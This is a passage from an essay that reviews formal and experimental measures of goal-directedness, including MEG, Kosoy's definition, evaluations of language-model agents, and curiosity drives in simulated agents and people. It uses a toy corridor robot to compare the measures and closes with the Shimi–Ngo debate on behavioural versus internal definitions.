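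The picker scores badly on every goal we try. "Press the other button" is about the shortest policy there is, so its g can't be much above zero, whether the goal is to change buttons often or to see few cells. The planner does no better in the plain corridor, because an agent following the wall-to-wall rule sees all 11 cells just as fast, and that rule is also very short. The planner can get a high score only across a wider range of places, with levers, locked doors and different floor plans, because a policy that did as well there would need either a huge table or some way of working out routes.

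Kosoy noticed a remaining difficulty. "Do whatever is best for U, given ζ" itself describes a policy, and this description is only a fixed amount longer than U and ζ, although carrying it out might take longer than the age of the universe. Her first answer was to define a policy's complexity to include not only program length but also the time and memory needed to prepare the policy beforehand and to run it. She took logarithms of the times, so that trying every string of n bits adds about as much complexity as storing n bits.

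She later realised that the version with program length alone also makes sense, because the beliefs can mix so many environments that no program could act perfectly on those beliefs. But under that version, only a policy that no computer can run could have unlimited g. For robots in corridors, the version that penalises computation seems more useful.

As with Fernandez's standard, the observer has to choose a programming language, and for the second version must also choose a weight for each resource. The search over goals and beliefs is unlimited, and no general method can find the length of the shortest program for a policy. Kosoy listed how much computation it takes to evaluate g among the open problems. She also conjectured that a policy that is sufficiently intelligent in this sense has well-defined beliefs and goals, but later said she thought her formal statement of the conjecture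 was false.

### Better than chance

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG is how much better we can predict an agent's actions by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random. A computer can calculate it, at least in small worlds.

An agent may pursue a goal well or badly, so they first work out what an agent with a given utility function would do at each level of competence. For every level of expected utility an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so as to assume nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its success. In a world where the current state contains everything relevant, these policies have the form

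π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, allowing for the fact that later choices will also be partly random. If β is 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score of a policy π for a known utility function U is

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/|A|) ) ]

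where |A| is the number of available actions and the sum runs over all the agent's decisions.

Their simplest example is a mouse with cheese on its left or right. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%. This prediction has an average log probability of −0.50 nats, compared with −0.69 for giving left and right equal odds, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two actions.

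If nobody knows the utility function, the observer specifies a set of candidates and takes the highest score:

MEG(π) = max over U in the set of MEG_U(π)

Multiplying a utility function by a constant doesn't change the score, and an agent scores zero for anything it can't influence. An agent that chooses between two buttons 15 times can score at most 15 bits, which it reaches if its policy is the only one that does best for the goal or the only one that does worst.

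The planner falls just short of this. Suppose that its utility is the number of cells it has seen and that the state includes a record of them. Of the 32,768 possible sequences of presses, only two let it see all 11 cells in 15 steps, one starting right and the other left. We can't predict the first press from the goal, but once we know it we can predict the other 14, so the planner scores 14 bits.

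The picker also scores 14 for seeing many cells, although it follows one of the only two sequences that see just two cells. MacDermott and colleagues note that a policy that does as badly as possible by a utility function scores as high as one that does as well as possible, because neither result is likely to be an accident. They mention that the score could be made negative when the agent does worse than random. The picker would then score −14 for seeing many cells, but it would score 14 again if the set of candidates also included seeing few cells.

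To test whether the picker has the goal of seeing few cells, we can start it in cell 1, beside the wall. An agent that wanted to see as little as possible would press "left" 15 times and never leave. The picker instead moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2. The goal of seeing few cells still predicts its seven returns from cell 2, but predicts none of its eight presses of "right" better than chance, so the picker scores less than 7 bits out of 15. Swapping the controls, as we did before, would be a worse test, because an agent that had to discover the swap would also enter one new cell.

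MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and gets 10 points for being in the top right corner. It loses 10 points for being on a cliff between the two corners and 1 point for being anywhere else, and 30% of the time the wind blows it one square further up than it intended. In the first experiment, the agent chose at random on a certain proportion of its moves. When the goal was unknown, they searched through utility functions that depended only on which square the agent was in, represented by a small neural network. MEG scores are in nats.

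| Proportion of random moves | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores correctly fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random. The known-goal score is already very low when only a tenth of the moves are random. This is probably because the formula assumes that a competent agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, whereas this agent, when it moved randomly, was as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour.

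In the second experiment the agent always did as well as possible, but the target grew from one square to four, which made the goal easier.

| Squares in the target | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

More policies do well when the target is large, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it, and the known-goal score mostly falls. The unknown-goal score stays high because the agent always went to the nearest part of the target, and the narrower goal of reaching just those squares predicts its movements better than its real goal does. The measure can therefore attribute a more specific goal to an agent than the one its designers gave it. In the first row, the known-goal score is higher than the unknown-goal score, although a search that included the true goal should have done at least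 as well. The search may not find the best candidate, so its result is only a lower bound.

### Not able or not trying

A low score on any of these measures could mean that an agent isn't trying to reach the goal or that it isn't very good at reaching it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to keep these apart. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's capabilities for a given goal, and score it as

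GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_full − R_random)

Here R_actual is the agent's average result and R_random is the average result of acting at random. R_full is the best average result that any policy with the agent's capabilities could achieve. An agent that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, even if it does the task badly.

Suppose two people each have to build the tallest tower they can from two blocks, and that picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. Both build towers of 16 cm. One judges block heights well and could have managed 17 cm, so that person scores 0.5. The other can barely tell the blocks apart and could never average more than 16 cm, so that person scores 1.

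The difficulty is finding out what an agent could have done. Everitt and colleagues split tasks into parts, tested models on each part separately, and simulated how well a model would do on the whole task if it did every part as well as it had in isolation. The models worked with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, they had to build the tallest two-block tower, and could measure each block as often as they liked with a ruler whose typical error was 10% of the block's height. In another, they knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third, they also had to build the two towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace the chosen one and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia passage would appear. A fourth combined the third task with measuring the blocks.

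They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. No model clearly made full use of its capabilities in the two tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more.

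The score also differs from success. No model did the third task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well in the full task as when building was all they had to do. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built almost perfectly in isolation but no better than the others in the full task, so they scored lower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

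The tested models are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering because these often made up the environment's replies. A more lasting problem is that they have to infer capabilities from behaviour too. They assume that a model tries harder at a small task than at a large one, so a model that is equally careless at both would appear to be doing its best and score 1. They also score a model only on the goal in its instructions. If training has taught it to finish quickly, it may skip measurements to pursue that goal instead.

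In the corridor, the result can be the number of cells seen in 15 steps. A robot that presses buttons at random sees about 5.8 on average. The planner sees 11, the most possible, and scores 1. The picker sees 2, so if it could have seen 11 too, it scores (2 − 5.8)/(11 − 5.8), or about −0.7. The tally robot sees 10 on average. It scores about 0.8 if it could have planned its route, but 1 if it can only count visits and toss coins.

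The formula fails if we make the same allowance for the picker. If alternating is all it can do, R_full is also 2, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, and the picker scores 1 for seeking new cells. So the measure makes sense only for agents that can do better than chance, and we must first establish that they can.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, dealt with competence differently, by changing the situation without making it harder. They asked a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, to find its way to a goal square in grids of various sizes, with the whole grid in view. It made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls, but its performance didn't change significantly when they reflected or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that it was responding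 to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

They also added keys to the grids. When a locked door stood in the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistakes were moves towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key lying on one of them in 67% of runs. It also reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same grids without a key.

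The useless key is like the disconnected lever in our corridor, which the planner ignores. A model that had only faced locked doors would have looked perfectly goal-directed. Arghal and colleagues conclude that we should also look inside the model. We can't learn much about novelty from their tests, because they showed the model the whole grid, partly to remove the need to explore. Language models, including leading ones, had done poorly when they could see only part of the grid.

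### The choice of candidate goals

The experiments mostly used goals that concern the agent's location. The triangle's goals were balloons, and the searches in CliffWorld covered functions of the agent's square. The general definitions allow other kinds of goals, but a novelty-seeking agent can score very low if the experimenter tests only goals about location.

Suppose each of the 11 cells is a possible goal for the planner. If the goal is cell 1, the planner's ten steps left make sense, but its first five steps are mistakes. By the formula in Orseau and colleagues' method, describing the run then takes 15.6 bits, not counting the bits needed to specify the goal. That is more than if each step were chosen by tossing a coin, so the method classifies the planner as a device. Allowing the goal to change from cell 11 to cell 1 shortens the agent explanation, but the mechanical explanation is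 still much shorter.

MEG can even rank the two robots in the wrong order. The table shows the highest score each robot can get in the 15-step corridor with different sets of candidate goals.

| Candidate goals | Planner | Picker |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed value for each cell | At most 5 bits | 15 bits |
| Seeing many cells or seeing few | 14 bits | 14 bits |
| Any value for each cell at each step | 15 bits | 15 bits |

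In the first row, the predicted move depends only on the robot's cell. The planner moves right once and left once from each of cells 6 to 10, so no such prediction can beat a coin flip on those ten moves. The other five moves can each add at most one bit. The picker is easy to predict because, if cells 6 and 7 are worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, only its exact sequence stays on the valuable cells throughout. It therefore gets the maximum score.

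Everitt and colleagues' measure uses one goal supplied by the experimenter instead of a set of candidates, but a badly chosen goal causes the same problem. If we scored the planner on whether it finishes in cell 1, it would get full marks for the run we have been discussing. But if it started in cell 4 with 13 steps, it would finish in cell 11 and score worse than a random robot.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid naming particular goals by drawing them at random. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from choosing a random reward function and then acting nearly optimally for it than from choosing a policy at random:

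G(π) = P(π | random reward) / P(π | random policy)

They estimate this ratio by training a program to tell the two kinds of policy apart. In thousands of artificial worlds with ten states each, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. Policies that scored as more goal-directed tended to do so less often and to reach more states, which might suggest that a novelty-seeker would score well. But these policies assign an action to each state, and the rewards depend only on states or on steps between them. If a state is just a cell, the planner doesn't have a policy of this kind, because what it does in cell 8 depends on where it has been.

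As with the robot's log earlier, we can include novelty by adding the cells seen so far to the state. The corridor then has 216 states instead of 11, which is manageable, but the number grows quickly in larger environments, and calculating MEG soon becomes impractical. MacDermott and colleagues warn that this may happen in any large problem.

A good fit is also less impressive when the set of goals is wider. Orseau and colleagues' method accounts for this with a penalty that grows by one bit each time the number of equally weighted goals doubles. Kosoy's definition penalises longer goals. MEG has no such penalty, so widening the set can raise the score but never lower it. In the last row of the table, a goal can specify which cell to be in after each step, and every possible sequence of presses gets the full 15 bits. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent with no randomness in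 its policy always gets the maximum score if the goals can concern its own actions. They advise leaving actions out, and mention a penalty for complicated goals as an alternative. Rajcic and Søgaard think such scores describe how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system, partly because the scores depend on the observer's choices.

More data can make up for some of this if a single utility function has to fit all of it. Suppose we add a run of 13 steps from cell 4. Only one of the 8,192 possible sequences lets the robot see all 11 cells, and the planner follows it, which adds 13 bits to its score for seeing many cells. The picker shuttles between cells 4 and 5, although an agent that valued cells 6 and 7 would have gone there. A goal that requires the robot to be in cell 7 after one step can't be met from cell 4.

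MEG covers only the situations that the agent usually gets into, and MacDermott and colleagues left its extension to altered situations for later work. Two almost identical policies can therefore receive very different scores if their first actions differ and lead them to different places. An experimenter who pools several runs also has to decide which ones to include. For example, the picker sees the smallest possible number of cells from every starting point except the two ends of the corridor, so an experimenter who never starts it at either end will keep concluding that its goal is to see as few cells as possible.

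## What do agents that seek novelty do?

The planner in the corridor aimed to see as many cells as possible, and it often had a floor plan. Researchers who study exploration usually give their simulated agents no map, food or points. Instead, the agent gets an internal reward whenever it encounters something that counts as interesting, and it learns which actions lead to more reward. Its behaviour depends heavily on what counts as interesting.

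Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025), in *Merits of Curiosity*, define the main possibilities. An agent that seeks novelty gets more reward for places it has seldom visited:

novelty(s) = −log p(s)

Here p(s) is the share of time the agent has spent in state s, adjusted slightly so that it is never zero. A room where a robot has spent half its time is worth 1 bit, and one where it has spent an eighth of its time is worth 3 bits.

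An agent that seeks surprise gets more reward for results it didn't expect:

surprise(s, a, s′) = −log P̂(s′ | s, a)

where P̂ is the agent's current estimate of the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. An agent that seeks information gain gets more reward the more it has to revise that estimate:

information gain = D(P̂ before ‖ P̂ after)

where D measures how far apart the two estimates are. Suppose a door in a building with 100 rooms always leads to the same room, and a robot starts out thinking that any of the rooms might be behind it. With the updating rule that Gruaz and colleagues used, its surprise is 6.6 bits the first time it goes through, 1.0 the second time and 0.6 the third. Its information gain is 0.93 bits the first time and only 0.08 the second. If the door led at random to either of two rooms, surprise would settle at about one bit per trip, while information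 gain would still dwindle to nothing.

Empowerment is the amount of control an agent has over what happens next. Formally, it is max I(A; S′ | s), the most information that the choice of action can carry about the next state. In a room with eight doors to eight different rooms, empowerment is 3 bits. If all the doors led to the same room, or each led to a room picked at random each time it was opened, empowerment would be zero.

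### Six agents in a hundred states

Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents with each of these four drives and two others. One rewards an agent for reaching places that are hard to get to from elsewhere, and the other comes from the maximum occupancy principle, explained below. Each environment had 100 states, including up to four rooms of 16 states with corridors between them. Some environments had a room that was easy to fall back into, a room with many extra exits, or a room where every action led to a random neighbouring state. After 2,000 steps, the researchers checked how many states each agent had missed, how accurately it had learnt what its actions did, and how evenly it had spread its visits.

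Across 135 kinds of environment, information gain was generally the best drive for finding states and learning what actions do, while novelty was the best for visiting states evenly. Novelty never runs out, because visits to a familiar room become relatively rare again while the agent is elsewhere. So this kind of novelty-seeker keeps going round the building after it has seen everything, whereas the corridor planner would have nothing left to do.

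Visiting all states equally often can be useful. An agent that divides its time equally among 100 states returns to each one every 100 steps on average, so it tends not to leave any state unchecked for long. When Gruaz and colleagues added a reward in a random state after 2,000 steps without telling the agents, novelty-seekers were generally the fastest to find it. When the agents were told where the reward was, those that had sought information gain usually reached it first.

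The rankings changed with the layout. Novelty-seekers were among the best at finding states when most states lay in a straight line, but among the worst when the paths branched a lot. They sometimes went back to rarely visited places they already knew how to reach instead of trying doors they had never opened. An agent can therefore seek novelty and still be bad at finding new places. An equal mixture of novelty and information gain did nearly as well as the best single drive in almost every environment, on all three measures.

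Agents that sought empowerment explored badly. They didn't know what their actions would do in unexplored places, so they estimated they would have little control there and stayed away. Gruaz and colleagues call this naive empowerment, because earlier researchers mostly assumed the agent already knew how its world worked.

They also ran all six agents in environments with one room of each kind, to see where the agents would spend their time once they had learnt their way around.

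| Drive | Typical behaviour after learning |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Spreads its time almost evenly |
| Reaching isolated places | Much the same, but takes longer to settle into it |
| Surprise | Spends much of its time in the room with random results |
| Information gain | Moves at random, with nothing left to learn |
| Empowerment, given an accurate map | Stays mostly in the room with many exits |
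| Maximum occupancy | Resembles surprise, but with more random choices |

Given enough time and a suitable building, an observer could therefore use behaviour alone to tell several of these drives apart. A short record might not be enough. Gruaz and colleagues calculated the rewards that a randomly moving agent would have received while learning, and found a correlation of at least 0.87 between surprise and information gain.

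### Random and directed exploration

An agent can also find new things by accident. In random exploration, it sometimes tries an option other than the one that looks best, regardless of what it knows about the alternatives. In directed exploration, it chooses the options it has most to learn about. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* compares the two in a simulated rat choosing between the arms of a T-shaped maze. One arm always contains a small reward, and the other contains a large reward with a probability the rat doesn't know.

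The agents in this model evaluate a plan by adding up how much it will teach them about unknown probabilities, how clearly its results will reveal the current situation, and how much they like the results they expect. The underlying theory describes this as minimising surprise, because it treats the results an agent prefers as the ones it expects. Removing one of these terms produces an agent that explores differently.

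Three versions of the agent completed 100 simulated experiments of 32 trials each. The small reward was one food pellet and the large reward four. When the uncertain arm gave the large reward 85% of the time, it yielded an average of 3.4 pellets a trial, and the agent that sought to learn probabilities quickly came to prefer it. When the arm gave the large reward only 15% of the time, the same agent soon avoided it. An agent that explored at random reached the same preferences much more slowly. The third agent sought only to find out the current situation and to avoid ambiguous results, so it always took the safe arm.

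In another task, the uncertain arm was good on some trials and bad on others, and the rat could check a cue first. The agent that had always played safe now did best, because it checked the cue on every trial. What the others learnt on one trial was no use on the next.

Random and directed exploration differ in their timing. When the uncertain arm paid out half the time, the agent that sought to learn tried it often at first and then less and less, while the random explorer kept trying it at roughly the same rate. This is a useful test of whether exploration depends on what an agent has found out, though anyone testing real animals has to check that they aren't just getting tired or full.

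Random exploration can still help an agent find the better option. In a version of the task where the uncertain arm gave a reward 75% of the time, an agent that placed no value on learning and chose very consistently was unlikely ever to discover that this arm was better. An agent that chose more randomly did discover this and developed a weak preference for the arm.

### Variety as a goal

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) propose in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* that agents act to maximize the variety of their possible future paths, or histories. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. On this view, animals eat so they can keep moving and doing different things, whereas most theories treat movement as a way to get food.

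A step counts for more the less probable it was. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that −log p, multiplied by a constant, is the only smooth measure of this kind for which the expected variety of a path is the sum of the expected variety of its steps. For example, a step with probability 1/2 followed by a step with probability 1/4 gives 1 + 2 = 3 bits, and the two-step path has probability 1/8, which is also worth 3 bits. Averaged over everything that might happen, the measure becomes entropy, and the value of a state is

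V(s) = E [ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

where H(A | s) is how unpredictable the agent's choice of action is and H(S′ | s, a) is how unpredictable the result is. The weights α and β say how much each matters, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, says how much the future matters.

In most of the simulations β was zero, so the agent scored only for the unpredictability of its own actions. This sounds very close to the dissimilar-action picker, but the picker would score nothing because its next button press is always predictable, while a robot that tosses a coin between two buttons would score one bit per step. The agent also differs from the picker in taking the future into account, which can change what it does.

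Suppose a robot can press "left", which drops it down a shaft where it can only sit still for ever, or "right", which takes it to a safe room where it will always have two buttons to choose from. The shaft is worth nothing, because an agent with only one possible action has no variety. If γ is 0, the robot ignores the future and falls down the shaft half the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' formula for the best policy gives a one in three chance of falling if γ is 0.5, and one in 513 if γ is 0.9.

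This is why the principle is the hardest case for drawing a sharp line between seeking variety and picking varied actions. Changing only γ, from one end of its scale to the other, takes the robot from choosing at random among its buttons, without regard to where they lead, to planning ahead to keep its options open. No value in between looks like the point where goal-directedness begins.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put such an agent in a grid of four rooms with a little food in a corner of each. It used one unit of energy per step, could store 100, and died if it ran out. It built up its reserves and travelled through all four rooms. An agent that sought food as its reward spent most of its time beside one food source, and an agent that moved at random starved before seeing much of the grid. When the maximum-occupancy agent was low on energy, it headed for food and its route hardly varied.

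In another simulation, a cat chased a mouse that followed the same principle. The mouse lured the cat round an obstacle to get at the food, and went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A mouse rewarded only for being alive came to prefer going clockwise, and did so in up to 90% of its circuits. The maximum-occupancy mouse kept away from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving. A simulated four-legged robot learnt to walk, jump and spin without being rewarded for it. When it started far from food and could die of hunger, it went straight to the food and wandered only afterwards.

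If we treat these agents as trying to keep their options open, we can predict that they will go straight to the nearest food when they are low on energy, and that they will stay away from cats and cliffs. Someone who had seen an agent only when it was full of energy might think that it moved at random, and would be surprised to see it going straight to food. The results support these predictions, but they are less independent than they look, because Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues calculated or approximated the best policy for a formula in which death is worth nothing. It would have been strange if the agents hadn't tried to survive. The comparison with reward-seeking agents is also a little unfair, because those agents got their variety from random actions that were as likely in danger as in safety.

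An agent that keeps its options open won't necessarily explore. In our 11-cell corridor, where nothing is dangerous and both buttons always work, the maximum-occupancy agent would choose between them at random at every step, however much it valued the future. It would therefore see about 5.8 cells in 15 steps, the same as the random robot. If we gave it the 15 spare buttons that do nothing, it would press them as readily as the two that work, and would see only about 2.3 cells. Raising β wouldn't help, because the result of each press is certain.

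The agent also isn't drawn to a place because it is new. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say their agents differ from novelty-seekers because what attracts them doesn't depend on what they have experienced. Carrying such an agent through half the corridor beforehand wouldn't make it more likely to head for the other half.

Unlike the picker, this agent changes what it does according to where its actions lead, and it gives up variety now to have more later. The earlier requirement that a goal concern only the results of actions would exclude both, but it seems better to say that this agent has an unusual goal, which is to have a long future in which it could do many different things. As with the night watchman's wish to be unpredictable, we can't score this goal on a single history.

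### The noisy television

Suppose an agent that seeks surprise comes across a television that shows random pictures. The agent can never predict the next picture, so it may never leave. Researchers in machine learning call this the noisy-television problem.

Researchers don't entirely agree about which agents would get stuck watching meaningless pictures. Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, suggest that a viewer seeking information gain might watch forever, not knowing that the pictures contain no hidden message. But in Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, agents that sought information gain lost interest. The difference probably depends on what the viewer thinks it could learn. Gruaz and colleagues' agents only estimated how often each state followed each action, and those estimates soon settled. A viewer willing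 to consider ever more complicated codes would always have another one to test.

How long a novelty-seeking agent watches a television depends on how many different pictures the television can show. The random room in those simulations had 16 of the 100 states, so an agent that spread its time evenly across states would spend about 16% of it there. If a television could show thousands of pictures and the agent treated each as a separate state, the same agent would spend nearly all its time watching television.

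Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, tested whether people get distracted in the same way. Participants saw one image at a time and chose one of three discs below it, which took them to another image. Six images led in sequence to a cash prize, and two others were traps. One disc on the fourth image led to a set of 50 more images. From each of these, two discs always led to a random one of the others, and the third led back to the fourth image.

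Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the experimenters made two of them so unlikely to turn up that everyone could be expected to find the same one. This prize was worth 2 francs for 21 of the 57 participants analysed, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. Once the people in the 4-franc group had found it, they had no financial reason to look further.

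The less the prize was worth, the more time people spent among the random images on later rounds. Those who had found only 2 francs showed no sign of searching less over the rounds, although they could in principle have worked out that the random images led nowhere. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept returning to the random images. Confusion about the route doesn't seem to explain this, because 30 of the 57 participants could afterwards reconstruct the whole path from the traps to the last image before the prize.

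Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted several models to the participants' choices, and every model accounted for a desire for money. A model that added novelty did best, followed by one that added information gain. The novelty model predicted more than 40% of choices in the first round and more than 60% in the last, compared with 33% by chance. It has about 30 parameters, and the researchers describe it as a way of summarising the data that may not reflect how people think. They add that participants could keep choosing new images, which is more like changing channels or scrolling through social media than watching a screen of static.

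A novelty-seeker would have had good reason to stay among the random images. They made up 50 of the 58 images that weren't prizes, so an agent that wanted to see all 58 equally often would have spent 86% of its time on them.

An agent that stays in front of a noisy television hasn't necessarily failed. Its designer may have wanted it to map the building, but the agent needn't share that goal. If it seeks surprise, the television provides an endless supply. We could test this by unplugging the television. An agent that seeks surprise should then go and look for something else it can't predict. If it stays in front of the blank screen, it probably wasn't seeking surprise.

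An agent can also fail by its own standard. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues gave random results some weight in the maximum-occupancy formula, their agent was drawn to a room where its actions had unpredictable effects. It couldn't reliably get to food from there, so staying too long put its future at risk. Agents that gave more weight to the future spent less time in the room. In a similar test with a cart balancing a pole, agents that valued random results spent more time on the unpredictable half of the track, which in some cases shortened their lives considerably. Whether we should expect a variety-seeker to stay alive therefore depends on how far ahead it looks and what kind of variety it values.

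Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a paradox in which a gambler following the maximum occupancy principle would never want to leave a roulette table because it offers so many possible bets. But if the gambler could run out of money, the same principle would be a reason to stop, because bankruptcy would end the betting.

### Is curiosity goal-directed?

Some neuroscientists would object to calling a novelty-seeker goal-directed. In *Curiosity-driven exploration*, Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues (2023) report a growing consensus that curious behaviour is not goal-directed, meaning that exploratory actions aren't aimed at a goal or at completing a task. In one of their examples, monkeys choose actions because they lead to new pictures, even though their choices don't affect how much food or drink they get.

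On the behavioural account, those monkeys might well be goal-directed, with new pictures as the goal. The review says that researchers often interpret curious actions as attempts to collect internal rewards such as novelty, but it seems to use "goal" only for something beyond the exploration, such as food, money or a finished task.

Other researchers use the term differently. *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration* applies it to any exploration that aims to reduce uncertainty. In the cash-prize experiment, Modirshanechi and colleagues use "goal-directed exploration" for the search for money, as opposed to exploration when there is no reward to find, although two of them also worked on the review. Moreno-Bote and colleagues define a goal as a plan with an ending state, such as drinking at a particular well, and distinguish it from an objective, which persists.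 In their terms, a novelty-seeking robot has one lasting objective and acquires a new goal each time it sets off for another room.

So most of the disagreement is about definitions. All of these researchers could accept that an animal may reliably find its way to new things without having a task to finish. But there are also two factual questions that a choice of definition won't settle.

One question is how flexible curious behaviour is. Many animals turn towards a new sight or sound almost at once, and respond less as it becomes familiar. Mice sniff when they notice an unfamiliar light or sound, as well as an unfamiliar smell. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues say that a fixed policy of seeking whatever novelty or surprise is immediately available can model these reactions. If a mouse kept sniffing when it learned nothing by doing so, and never tried anything else, we would have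 little reason to call this goal-directed. The monkeys are a better case because they had to learn which actions brought new pictures. We could use perturbation tests like those in the corridor to find out how far either animal adapts.

The other question is whether animals explore to get rewards or seek rewards so that they can go on exploring. Moreno-Bote and colleagues favour the second view. They cite experiments in which rats preferred exploring a maze to staying in a cage with free food, and monkeys gave up some reward for information that didn't earn them any. This is good evidence that the animals weren't exploring just to get the food or drink on offer. But it doesn't establish the maximum occupancy principle, on which exploration is the ultimate aim of everything they do. An animal could want food and new experience separately, and natural selection could have favoured the second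 desire because curious animals tend to find more food. Gruaz and colleagues' simulations make that plausible, since the agents that explored best were also good at finding rewards they hadn't been looking for.

To separate these possibilities, we would have to see what animals do when exploring no longer helps them get anything else. The people who had already found the 4-franc prize were in roughly that position. They explored less than those who could still win more money, but some kept exploring. This took them time but no money. An experiment that charged a few centimes for each random image would show how much they valued the novelty.

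## Can behaviour settle the matter, or must one look inside?

Adam Shimi, who co-wrote a review of the literature on goal-directedness, argued that the concept should depend only on behaviour. He started from two questions that Shah had raised: whether an advanced AI has to be goal-directed, and whether it would be safer if it were less so. People who ask these questions want to use goal-directedness to predict a system's safety and competitiveness. Both depend only on what the system does, so Shimi concluded that goal-directedness should too. Otherwise, two systems could be equally safe and competitive but differ in goal-directedness, which would make it a poor predictor of either property.

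Ngo replied that goal-directedness is only one of the things that affect safety. He compared it to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps us predict whether they will hit us, but two equally angry people may not be equally dangerous, because one may be so tired that he goes to bed. Ngo also thought a behavioural definition of anger would miss a lot, because angry people often fantasise about punching someone and calm people can pretend to be angry.

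Another commenter thought that Shimi had cause and effect the wrong way round. Suppose we want to predict whether someone will be fit for work tomorrow, and this depends only on their symptoms. Flu is still the cause of those symptoms rather than the symptoms themselves. Similarly, goal-directedness may be an inner condition that causes the behaviour we care about.

Shimi agreed that his original argument probably failed, but he still thought that two systems should count as equally goal-directed if they would behave the same way in all situations and at all times. For example, if we want the concept of anger only to predict punches, it doesn't matter whether someone is really angry, as long as they would act exactly like an angry person whatever happened. Shimi accepted that nobody could ever know a system's complete behaviour, and that in practice we have to study what is inside it to work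 out what it will do.

Ngo thought this made the case too remote to matter. He doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behaved identically but thought differently, except with an infinite lookup table. He compared Shimi to someone who tells a rocket engineer to find a new concept of length because an engine and a door handle would be the same length at the speed of light. Even a finite table quickly becomes absurdly large. In our corridor with the lever, the robot has three possible actions at each of 25 steps, so a table covering every sequence of actions would need about 424 billion entries, and it would be useless in any other corridor.

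This is a good reason not to build everyday concepts around lookup tables. But it doesn't give us a case in which we would need to tell two systems apart to predict them, even though they would do the same thing in every situation. Shimi's remaining claim therefore seems right for prediction, though it may not be for other purposes. He allowed, for example, that someone's well-being probably isn't just a matter of behaviour.

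Shimi later restated his view in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, partly because people might have taken him for a behaviourist who denied that systems have beliefs and desires. He now said that we need to better understand the range of things a goal-directed system might do. Even someone who defines goal-directedness by internal structure needs this, since any such structure would make the system behave in some ways and not others. He thought the main way he could be wrong was if nobody could describe that range precisely enough to be useful.

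### Looking for the goal

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo gives another reason to look inside. A system can try to achieve something without taking the best actions to achieve it, and he thinks we have to examine how such a system thinks to find out its goals. He also distinguishes an agent's own goals from what its designers or evolution shaped it to do well. For example, an insect can contribute to a complex colony by following its instincts without understanding what they are for.

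Ngo lists six abilities that make a system goal-directed, each of which comes in degrees. We can apply them to two of the corridor robots. The tally robot steps to whichever neighbouring cell it has visited less often, while the planner works out which route will let it see the most cells.

| Ability | What it involves | Tally robot | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | None | Very little, though its floor plan shows where it is |
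| Planning | Considering many sequences of actions, including long ones | Compares two single steps | Compares whole routes |
| Consequentialism | Choosing plans by the value of their outcomes | Hardly any | Yes |
| Scale | Responding to effects that are far away or far in the future | One cell | The whole corridor |
| Coherence | Being united behind the plan it judges best | No conflict, but no plan | Yes |
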